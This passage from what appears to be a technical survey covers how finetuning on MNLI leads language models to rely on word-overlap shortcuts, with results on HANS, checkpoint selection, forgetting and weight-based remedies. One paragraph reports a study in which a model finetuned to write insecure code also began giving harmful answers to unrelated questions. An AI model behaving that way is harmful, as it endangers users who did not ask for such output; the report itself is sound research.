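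An in-distribution test is therefore not enough to identify the rule a model has learned. One model may work out who did what to whom, while another checks only whether the words match. If they give the same answers on all but six of the 9,815 pairs, their scores can differ by at most 0.06 percentage points. A high score rules out any rule that often fails on ordinary pairs, but the model may still be using one that fails only on rare pairs.

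D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a model has to use a shortcut to get the best in-distribution score. Identically trained models should all have the same defect if the failure is structural, but underspecification makes them differ.

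Both the training data and random differences between runs seem to have affected the 100 copies of BERT. The data pushed them all in the same direction, since even the best copy was only slightly above chance on the opposing pairs and none could handle passives. How far each copy went was random. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many points that fit the data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found that the copies that did relatively well on these pairs and the copies that failed lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

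Research groups have also reported different HANS scores for BERT-base after finetuning on all of MNLI. One source is *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020).

| Source | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 84.6 | 52.4 |
| *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* | 84 | 56.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 85.1 | 61.6 |
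| Rajaee and colleagues | 84.2 | 63.9 |

The 56.7% figure is the average of the paper's six category means, and the 61.6% figure comes from a fifth of HANS. The MNLI scores differ by about one point, and the HANS scores differ by more than 11. Each figure is an average over several runs, and where the source reports a spread, it is less than two points, so random seeds alone probably don't explain the difference. Some detail of the training setup must matter, and nobody could have noticed it from the MNLI scores.

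All of these models had classifier heads and were trained on the full training set. The few-shot experiments of Rajaee and colleagues suggest that models finetuned with prompts can differ just as much in how they generalize, even when their MNLI scores are similar. With balanced samples at K = 512, their three BERT models averaged 53.2% on MNLI with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but 15.8% on opposing HANS pairs with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. With ordinary samples of the same size, the models did not vary in this way, because every model got almost all the opposing pairs wrong.

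### Choosing a checkpoint or a setting

Finetuning involves choices such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to keep. The standard practice is to choose the options that score highest on in-distribution validation data. If that score is unrelated to how much the model relies on the shortcut, choosing this way will produce a robust model only by luck.

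D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely accuracy on MNLI tracks accuracy on HANS. They pretrained BERT-large five times with different random seeds and finetuned each version on MNLI 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. If the scores were normally distributed, picking the model with the best MNLI score would improve the expected HANS score by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

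Choosing models by their ordinary test scores can also mean rejecting the more robust one. Ravuru and Srivastava compared ordinary finetuning of BERT-base with a version of their debiasing method. The debiased models scored slightly lower on MNLI (83.7%, against 84.6% with ordinary finetuning) but much higher on the opposing lexical overlap pairs (54.3%, against 9.5%). Their score on those pairs varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. Still, a researcher who looked only at MNLI would reject the method because it scored 0.9 points lower.

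When models are this close, the validation score is a poor guide even to in-distribution accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 finetuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise left it unclear whether choosing the "best" checkpoint was any better than keeping the last one for language models finetuned on mathematics.

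Choosing a checkpoint on challenge data works somewhat better than choosing it on MNLI. Zhou and colleagues finetuned BERT-base ten times and tracked its accuracy on many test sets during training. Scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but correlated only weakly with scores on the challenge sets. The researchers then split each challenge set, using 80% to choose a checkpoint and 20% to test it. Choosing this way instead of on MNLI raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on a test of numerical reasoning.

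The gain on HANS is small, and it may overstate the benefit because HANS has only 30 templates, so a random split puts near-copies of the same sentences in both parts. Zhou and colleagues warn that challenge sets are easy to overfit. The spread between runs hardly changed (from 1.57 to 1.51 points), so some runs never produced a checkpoint as good as the best from other runs.

In many other settings, in-distribution accuracy does predict out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong positive correlation across a wide range of image models and datasets, with some exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where the correlation is negative, and pointed out that researchers who select models by in-distribution score will miss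 the best out-of-distribution ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify noisy labels combined with irrelevant features as one possible cause.

In Utama and colleagues' results, the four pretrained models rank almost the same on MNLI (51.1%, 48.2%, 45.3% and 43.5%) as on HANS before finetuning. But when a single model is finetuned on more examples, its MNLI score rises and its HANS score falls. A correlation across pretrained models is therefore no reason to trust the in-distribution score when choosing how to finetune one of them.

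### Whether one challenge set is enough

HANS reveals a failure that MNLI misses, but it tests for only one kind. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with accuracy on another stress test that targets word overlap, and close to zero with accuracy on tests of antonyms and spelling errors. HANS also has no pairs with low word overlap, where finetuned models too often reject valid inferences.

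In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with larger generative models. They used Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models, with 7 to 32 billion. They finetuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, with three runs per setting. The finetuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The prompt gave the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, then "Yes or No?", and the model's probabilities for those two words determined the label. They removed neutral pairs, so random guessing scores 50% everywhere.

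During training, they tested each model on seven out-of-distribution sets. One was MNLI or SNLI, whichever they had not used for training. The others were HANS, PAWS, RTE (general inference), SciTail (science exam questions), WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) and ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models).

The scores on two test sets will often rise together simply because the model is learning the task. To remove this common cause, Boglioni and colleagues first predict each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same checkpoint. For checkpoint t and test set d, the residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

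$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\!\left(s_t^{\text{in}}\right)$$

Here s is an accuracy and f is a curve fitted to all the checkpoints. The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation of their residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \operatorname{corr}\!\left(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\right)$$

It is positive if checkpoints that do better than expected on one set also tend to do better than expected on the other. The following example uses four checkpoints, invented scores and a straight line for f:

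| In-distribution score | HANS: actual | HANS: predicted | HANS: residual | PAWS: actual | PAWS: predicted | PAWS: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 52 | +2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 54 | 56 | −2 | 52 | 54 | −2 |
| 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 62 | 58 | +4 |
| 90 | 66 | 64 | +2 | 60 | 62 | −2 |

The actual HANS and PAWS scores correlate at 0.72, which suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing. But once the general improvement is removed, the residuals correlate at −0.41, so doing better than expected on HANS goes with doing slightly worse than expected on PAWS.

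In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and neither training set gave clearer results. Boglioni and colleagues (2026) later added a third model family, SmolLM, and came to the same conclusion.

The accuracies of the two largest models show why this matters in practice. These are the results after finetuning on 128 MNLI examples, with the spread over three runs:

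| Test set | OPT-30B (%) | OLMo2-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.0 ± 5.9 | 87.4 ± 12.0 |
| HANS | 59.3 ± 6.2 | 61.5 ± 7.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 ± 14.2 | 81.8 ± 24.8 |
| RTE | 71.2 ± 3.2 | 69.2 ± 4.0 |
| SciTail | 74.7 ± 3.2 | 53.7 ± 9.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 5.4 |
| WNLI | 50.7 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 12.5 |
| PAWS | 48.6 ± 1.5 | 66.9 ± 2.6 |

OPT and OLMo2 perform about equally well on MNLI and HANS, but OPT is 21 points ahead on science questions and OLMo2 is 15 to 18 points ahead on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS. HANS and PAWS both contain sentence pairs with the same words in a different order, yet of the two, only PAWS shows a large difference between the models.

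The accuracies are firmer evidence than the partial correlations. Successive checkpoints in a run are not independent, and there were only three runs per setting. Several models stayed close to 50% on some test sets throughout, so their residuals there may be mostly noise, and correlations between noisy residuals could easily change sign from one model to the next. Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen any of the test sets during pretraining. Their results support testing on several sets but do not prove that robustness to word overlap is unrelated to other kinds of robustness.

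A good score on a challenge set can also be accidental. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that when the training data are consistent with more than one rule, a model may do well on one out-of-distribution set because of hidden assumptions that do not hold on another.

### What a test report would need

Separate scores for supporting and opposing examples can show a loss that an average hides, even when the average includes a challenge set. Utama and colleagues report the mean of each model's in-distribution and challenge scores. For MNLI and HANS, this mean rose from 56.8% to 69.5% with finetuning, although the model had become much worse on opposing examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about out-of-distribution benchmarks in general, showing that pooling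 unlike examples can make accuracy on these benchmarks correlate positively with in-distribution accuracy.

**Several training runs.** A larger challenge set is no substitute for more runs. Zhou and colleagues show why by splitting the variance of accuracy over N examples into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

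Cᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. The variance in accuracy between runs has two parts, one from the variance of each Cᵢ and one from the covariance between them. The first part shrinks as the test set grows. The second does not if the new examples resemble the old ones, because a model tends to get similar examples right or wrong together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation between runs was 1.51 points, but the first part alone would give only 0.10. On MNLI, the standard deviation was 0.24 points, and the first part alone would give 0.18.

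How many runs are enough depends on the examples. For the 100 copies of BERT, the standard deviation on opposing lexical overlap pairs was 12 points. To distinguish two finetuning methods that differ by 10 points, with a margin of two standard errors, a researcher would need n runs of each, where

$$2 \times 12\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \le 10,$$

which gives n = 12. Most of the experiments on prompt-based finetuning used three or five.

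**More than one challenge set, and the score before finetuning.** Rajaee and colleagues' few-shot results come close to meeting all of these requirements. They include zero-shot scores, both halves of HANS, three runs for each K, and a second out-of-distribution set, WANLI, which GPT-3 and crowdworkers wrote together. As K went from zero to 512, BERT's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 61.4% on MNLI and fell from 58.0% to 46.2% on WANLI. Without the zero-shot score, a reader might think BERT had been that weak on WANLI from the start. The fall also shows that the damage extends beyond HANS's templates, although a growing tendency to answer "entailment" could explain the loss on both sets. Separate scores for WANLI's entailments and non-entailments would help to test that explanation.

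## What finetuning does to the pretrained weights, and how to limit it

Finetuning could cause the failures on opposing examples in two ways. It may overwrite the weights that stored information about word order, or it may preserve that information but add a rule ("the words match, so answer yes") that outweighs it. If the information is still there, a small correction to the finetuned weights might restore the model's ability to use it. Otherwise, the information must be protected during training or learned again afterwards.

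Utama and colleagues treat the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network abruptly loses the ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), this happens because training on the new task changes weights that matter for the old one.

### Telling erased knowledge from overridden knowledge

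A low score on HANS fits both explanations. One way to tell them apart is to freeze the finetuned model and train a small classifier on its internal vectors to predict who did what to whom. If this classifier is as accurate as one trained on the pretrained model's vectors, the information is still there and the finetuned model isn't using it.

Another way is to look for a correction that recovers the lost knowledge but is too small or too general to contain it. Other corrections are uninformative because they could supply the knowledge themselves. Training on new sentences about who chased whom might teach word order again, and copying back all the pretrained weights restores everything by definition.

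Palit, Draye and colleagues observed such a recovery with facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). As they trained a model on new facts alone, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered, and then slowly and permanently declined. The new facts could not have taught the model the old ones, so the old ones must have survived the collapse. Palit and colleagues found that finetuning had shifted the representations of all the old facts in a common direction, which blocked recall but preserved their relative positions. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. The later, permanent decline came from changes specific to each fact.

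Utama and colleagues did not run this kind of test for word order. The rough d′ comparison for HANS showed no clear loss after finetuning. That is consistent with finetuning overriding the knowledge, but the comparison is too imprecise to settle the question.

### From elastic weight consolidation to a simple penalty

The remedy that Utama and colleagues tried is to penalise weights for moving away from their pretrained values. It descends from elastic weight consolidation, the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Let θ stand for all the weights, D_A for the data of the old task and D_B for the data of the new one. The aim is to find the most probable weights given both datasets. By Bayes' rule,

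$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, and the last term doesn't depend on θ. The middle term contains everything the old data reveal about the weights. It is too complicated to compute, so the method approximates it near θ*, the weights at the end of the old training. The old loss is at a minimum there, so its slope is zero and its curvature determines how fast it rises:

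$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H (\theta - \theta^*)$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For RoBERTa-large, with 355 million weights, it would have about 10¹⁷ entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and estimate it with the Fisher information Fᵢ. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight i, so it is large for weights that strongly affect the old task. The loss becomes

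$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

Computing Fᵢ requires the old data, which for a language model means the pretraining text. That text is often unavailable or too large to use. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, therefore assume that a weight's importance is independent of which weight it is, and replace every Fᵢ with one constant F. If N is the number of pretraining examples and γ = NF, the penalty reduces to the squared distance from the pretrained weights:

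$$\frac{1}{2}\gamma \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

This step discards the part of the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered essential. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled differently. When they penalised changes to all weights equally, the network forgot much less of the old task but could not learn the new one properly, whereas with the Fisher weighting it learned both.

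Chen and colleagues get around this by fading the penalty out during training. Utama and colleagues use the same scheme, with L_FT as the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{FT} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(t-t_0))}$$

Here t is the training step, λ is 5,000, k is 0.01, and t₀ is 60% of the total steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, α is 0.002 at the start, 0.5 at step 600 and 0.98 at the end. The model therefore stays close to its pretrained weights for the first few hundred steps and then becomes increasingly free to fit the labelled examples.

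Even with a λ of 5,000, each step of ordinary gradient descent on the penalty would move a weight at most 5% of the way back to its pretrained value, because the learning rate is only 0.00001. The exact fraction is 0.00001 × 5,000 × (1 − α). Chen and colleagues apply this pull separately from the Adam optimiser's usual rescaling of gradients, which would otherwise weaken the penalty on weights with large task gradients.

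Because k is fixed, α rises only from 0.33 to 0.62 in a short run of 120 steps (ten epochs at K = 32), so the penalty is still strong when training stops. Utama and colleagues found that the penalty helped most at medium sample sizes such as K = 32, perhaps partly because the runs were shorter, but they did not vary the schedule to test this.

### What the penalty and freezing recover

Utama and colleagues compared the penalty with a simpler way to protect the pretrained weights, freezing the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers and training the rest. All the finetuned models below used K = 512.

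| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| With penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
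| 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty improved all three challenge scores, by 5.4 points on HANS, 7.5 on PAWS and 5.3 on the Scramble Test. It lowered scores by 1.6 points on MNLI, 0.6 on QQP and 0.5 on SNLI. It recovered 69% of what ordinary finetuning had lost from the zero-shot score on HANS, but only 34% on PAWS and 36% on the Scramble Test. The penalised models were still 2.4, 14.7 and 9.3 points below their zero-shot scores on the three tests. Their PAWS score of 37.1 is even below the 40.7 that a model would get by always answering "not duplicate", if the F1 is averaged over both labels.

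The whole gain on HANS could have come from a stricter cut-off for "entailment", even if the model used word order no better than before. The gain would still be useful, but the penalty could have produced it without preserving any knowledge.

The penalty also can't show whether ordinary finetuning erases knowledge or overrides it. Keeping the weights close to their starting values makes it harder both to overwrite old knowledge and to learn a new shortcut, so a penalised model might do better on HANS because it has learned less from MNLI. The model with 12 frozen layers is some evidence against this, since it lost 0.8 points on MNLI and gained nothing on HANS. A better control would be an ordinary model stopped when it reached 82.7% on MNLI.

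Freezing gave mixed results. With 18 frozen layers, HANS accuracy was 61.6%, the highest of any finetuned model, but MNLI accuracy fell by 7.8 points and the Scramble Test score by 4.8. Freezing 6 or 12 layers improved results on PAWS but left those on the other two challenge sets almost unchanged or slightly worse. By contrast, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found that freezing the bottom layers substantially reduced forgetting when a model learned several tasks in turn. It attributes that forgetting to a loss of "task alignment", or how a model applies its knowledge to a task, which is a different problem from reliance on a shortcut.

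The 18-layer result is the most informative about erasure. The 18 frozen layers output the same vectors as before finetuning, so whatever they encode about word order is intact, yet the Scramble Test score fell from 64.7% to 45.3%. The upper layers or the output layer must have caused the drop, either because they lost the ability to use that information or because they learned something that outweighs it. The failure therefore doesn't require erasure in the lower layers, although erasure may add to it when all layers are trainable.

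### Distorted features and the random output layer

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how finetuning can damage a model even when the training data contain no misleading correlation. It compares finetuning with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

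The theory uses a network with two linear layers. Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained layer already computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new output layer multiplies this by a single number v, which should be 1. x₂ is 0 in every training example, so the data constrain only the product v·b₁.

Linear probing leaves b₁ and b₂ at 1 and learns v = 1, which is right for every input. Finetuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² at its initial value of −1, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The finetuned model fits the training data exactly, but it multiplies x₂ by 0.79 when it should multiply it by 1. If v had started at 1, finetuning would have had no error to correct and would have left b₁ at 1.

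Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the pretrained features are good enough and that the test data go beyond the directions covered by the training data. Their lower bound on the out-of-distribution error grows with the distance between the starting output layer and the best one. The bound holds throughout training, so early stopping can't remove the problem. They propose training only the output layer first, then finetuning all the weights.

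They tested this on ten image datasets that differ from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then finetuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat finetuning on eight of the ten datasets. The two exceptions were designed to closely replicate the original data. When Kumar and colleagues chose stopping points and learning rates on the out-of-distribution data itself, finetuning reached 61.3%, still behind linear probing at 67.1%.

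The argument applies less directly to prompts, which add no new output layer. The pretrained output vectors for the label words work better than chance but are far from ideal, so some distortion is possible. However, a random output layer is probably not the main cause of the failure on HANS, because at K = 512 the prompted model was only 2.2 points better than the one with a classifier head.

The errors also differ. In the theory, the training labels follow the correct rule, and the model goes wrong because finetuning has adjusted some features and left others unchanged. A model finetuned on MNLI systematically predicts entailment for sentence pairs with high word overlap. Kumar and colleagues measured a general loss of out-of-distribution accuracy, and their remedy would not necessarily prevent a shortcut, because linear probing can also learn one if word overlap is easy to read from the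 pretrained features.

### General forgetting in larger models

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked larger generative models throughout supervised finetuning. In their main task, a model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training data, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

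LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new card values improved until about checkpoint 140 and then declined. Meanwhile, its accuracy under the old values kept rising and its in-distribution loss kept falling, so the ordinary test did not show the decline. Reinforcement learning, which rewards any correct equation, restored some of the lost accuracy if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but it rarely took the model above its earlier peak.

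Jin and colleagues call this out-of-distribution forgetting and do not test for a particular shortcut, but the task suggests one. A model that still counts a king as 10 will fail under the new rule even if its arithmetic is perfect, and the rising score under the old rule makes a general loss of arithmetic unlikely. The experiment varied the length of training on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show what more labelled examples would do.

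Jin and colleagues saw a similar decline in a broader test, in which they finetuned Qwen models on mathematical reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics fell from 55.3 to 51.1, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6. They report the 55.3 for the checkpoint with the best out-of-distribution score, but that checkpoint is probably the model before any finetuning. Its results on all six mathematics benchmarks match those given for the model before finetuning in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from the same group. If so, this test shows a decline from the start of finetuning and no early peak.

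The later paper also revives the weight penalty in a more selective form. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ, writes to one output direction uᵢ, and has a strength σᵢ. Jin and colleagues had found that the strengths stayed almost constant during training, while rotations of the directions accompanied forgetting. The new penalty therefore restrains changes among the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix and leaves the others free. If it covers all directions, it becomes the squared-distance penalty, which limited what the models could learn. This agrees with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' earlier results on digits.

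Ordinary finetuning on mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score outside mathematics from 54.1 to 52.7, while with the selective penalty it fell only to 53.4. The mathematics score was also higher with the penalty (39.2 versus 37.8). But ordinary finetuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's average outside mathematics from 41.6 to 43.3, so general forgetting is common but not inevitable. An average can also hide a severe loss on a single benchmark. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports at least one such loss in 13 of 14 combinations of model and finetuning task.

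In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) finetuned five LLaMA models to answer factual questions from memory, varying the training set from 60 examples to the full dataset. They sorted the training facts by how often the pretrained model could already complete them. They report that accuracy peaked at 240 examples and that models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

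That figure appears to compare different kinds of fact. It sets 1,920 facts that LLaMA-3-8B never completed correctly against 240 that it completed between a quarter and half of the time. For the unknown facts alone, the drop was 8.9 points. The runs that Ye and colleagues used to study the weights show how much depends on the kind of fact:

| How often the pretrained model knew the training facts | 240 examples (%) | 1,920 examples (%) | 1,920 examples, 20% of weights restored (%) |
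|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

With facts the model already knew well, more examples slightly improved accuracy. Most of the harm came from training on facts it didn't know.

The last column comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues ranked individual weights by how much finetuning had changed them, then reset the most-changed ones to their pretrained values. Resetting 20% of the weights undid about 92% of the total change, yet accuracy rose for every kind of training fact. When they reset 40%, accuracy fell below 25% for two of the five models trained on 1,920 examples.

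Much of the change was therefore unnecessary for answering questions. This doesn't prove that the finetuned model still contained the forgotten facts. A fifth of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model can hold a lot of knowledge, so resetting them may have put the facts back. The experiment measures how much the model forgets facts in general, and it has no test questions where a surface heuristic would give the wrong answer.

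### Removing a shortcut from the weight change

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, measured reliance on shortcuts directly, including word overlap in MNLI and QQP. They finetuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and computed the change in each weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$$

They then applied singular value decomposition to this change, kept only its strongest components, and added those back to the pretrained weights. The method needs no further training.

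Their measure is essentially the heuristic gap, applied to whichever shortcut each dataset contains. With the best setting for each model and dataset, the gap shrank by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The largest reduction was on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, where the shortcut is to label a comment toxic because it mentions certain groups of people. The smallest was on MNLI.

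Two controls suggest that the order of the components matters. Keeping the weakest components lowered accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. Sun and Troitskii propose that finetuning puts broad patterns of the task into the strongest components and less consistent regularities, including shortcuts, into the weaker ones.

The results don't yet establish this for word overlap. The best settings kept only 5% to 20% of the components, so the repaired models had moved a long way back towards the pretrained ones. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement on MNLI and QQP may come from this partial return. Truncation doesn't require knowing which examples the shortcut harms, but choosing the best setting does, because they defined it by its effect on the gap.

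If the gap shrinks but average accuracy stays the same, one group loses as much accuracy as the other gains, because the test sets give both groups equal weight. For example, if a model has 95% accuracy on one group and 65% on the other, reducing the gap by 23% while keeping the average at 80% gives about 91.5% and 68.5%. Answering "entailment" less readily would have the same effect.

**Blocking a direction during training.** Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted feature at the opposite end, in the strongest component of the weight change. Their method, GRASP, first finetunes the model normally with LoRA and finds the strongest output and input directions, u and v, of each matrix's change. It then discards that model and trains again from the pretrained weights, removing from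 every gradient g the part that lies along those directions:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

In two dimensions, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the blocked direction is (1, 0), finetuning uses only (0, 4). It doesn't change what the pretrained model already had along the blocked direction.

GRASP was tested on traits that finetuning spreads beyond the task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. After ordinary finetuning of a 32-billion-parameter coding model, 4.0% of its coherent responses to general questions were harmful. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code, its assigned task, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% without GRASP.

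In another test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues finetuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer to political questions outside finance rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary finetuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the model's financial advice, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 before finetuning to 0.77 with ordinary finetuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

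These experiments measure spurious correlations that a model picks up from its training data, so they are closer to the overlap problem than tests of forgotten facts are. But they include no sentence pairs on which a heuristic gives the wrong label. And because GRASP retrains the model from its original weights, its success doesn't show whether the ordinary model had lost any earlier knowledge.

The two methods may differ on where to look because they deal with different kinds of feature. GRASP's theory assumes that the unwanted feature runs uniformly through all the training examples and produces larger gradients than the task itself. An insecure-code dataset written in a single malicious style may well meet that condition, but MNLI probably doesn't, since only 0.6% of its pairs have full overlap and even partial overlap predicts the label inconsistently. The strongest component of a model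 finetuned on MNLI could then mostly reflect the task, and blocking it would do more harm than good. The type of finetuning may also matter. Sun and Troitskii found that models trained with LoRA on CivilComments never combined high accuracy with a small gap, which they attribute to LoRA forcing the task and the shortcut into the same few directions.

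## When larger models, longer training or far more data reverse the trend

Utama and colleagues saw reliance on the overlap shortcut grow in models with at most 355 million parameters, finetuned on at most 1,536 pairs. In studies of larger models and much larger training sets, accuracy on HANS instead rose with more training data or more passes over it.

### Seven sizes of one model

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) finetuned seven of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. All seven had the same pretraining data, so differences between them should come from size. The training samples contained 2, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples, split equally between two labels, so the largest corresponds to K = 64. They drew ten random samples of each size from MNLI (without its neutral pairs), from RTE, a small inference dataset,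 and from Quora Question Pairs. The prompt was just the two texts and a question mark, with "Yes" and "No" as label words. They tested the inference models on the lexical overlap part of HANS and the paraphrase models on PAWS.

For the smallest models, the results agree with those of Utama and colleagues. In-distribution accuracy rose with more examples, but accuracy on HANS stayed low. For the larger models, accuracy on HANS rose too. The paraphrase results can't confirm either pattern, because OPT hardly learned the task. With 16 examples, only 10 of the 70 finetuned models did better on Quora's questions than a baseline that always gives the more common answer.

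Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2021 results to model size. This fits their own comparison, but OPT-30B and RoBERTa-large also differ in other ways. OPT-350M has about as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, yet with 16 examples it scored only 50% to 52% on HANS with every method they tried, while RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% before any finetuning. OPT-350M may therefore have had no sensitivity to word order to lose. There are no zero-shot scores for any of the OPT models, so the rise with more data is measured from the smallest samples, not from the pretrained model.

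Runs with more data also trained for more steps. Each run lasted 40 epochs with up to 32 examples per step, so training took 40 steps with 16 examples and 160 steps with 128. Part of the improvement could come from the extra steps.

The larger models can't have learned to use word order from counterexamples in the sample. At the rates found in MNLI, a sample of 128 entailments and contradictions contains on average about one fully overlapping entailment and 0.08 fully overlapping contradictions. If OPT-30B got better at rejecting false entailments, it must have used something from pretraining that the ordinary examples helped it apply.

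### Which checkpoint to keep

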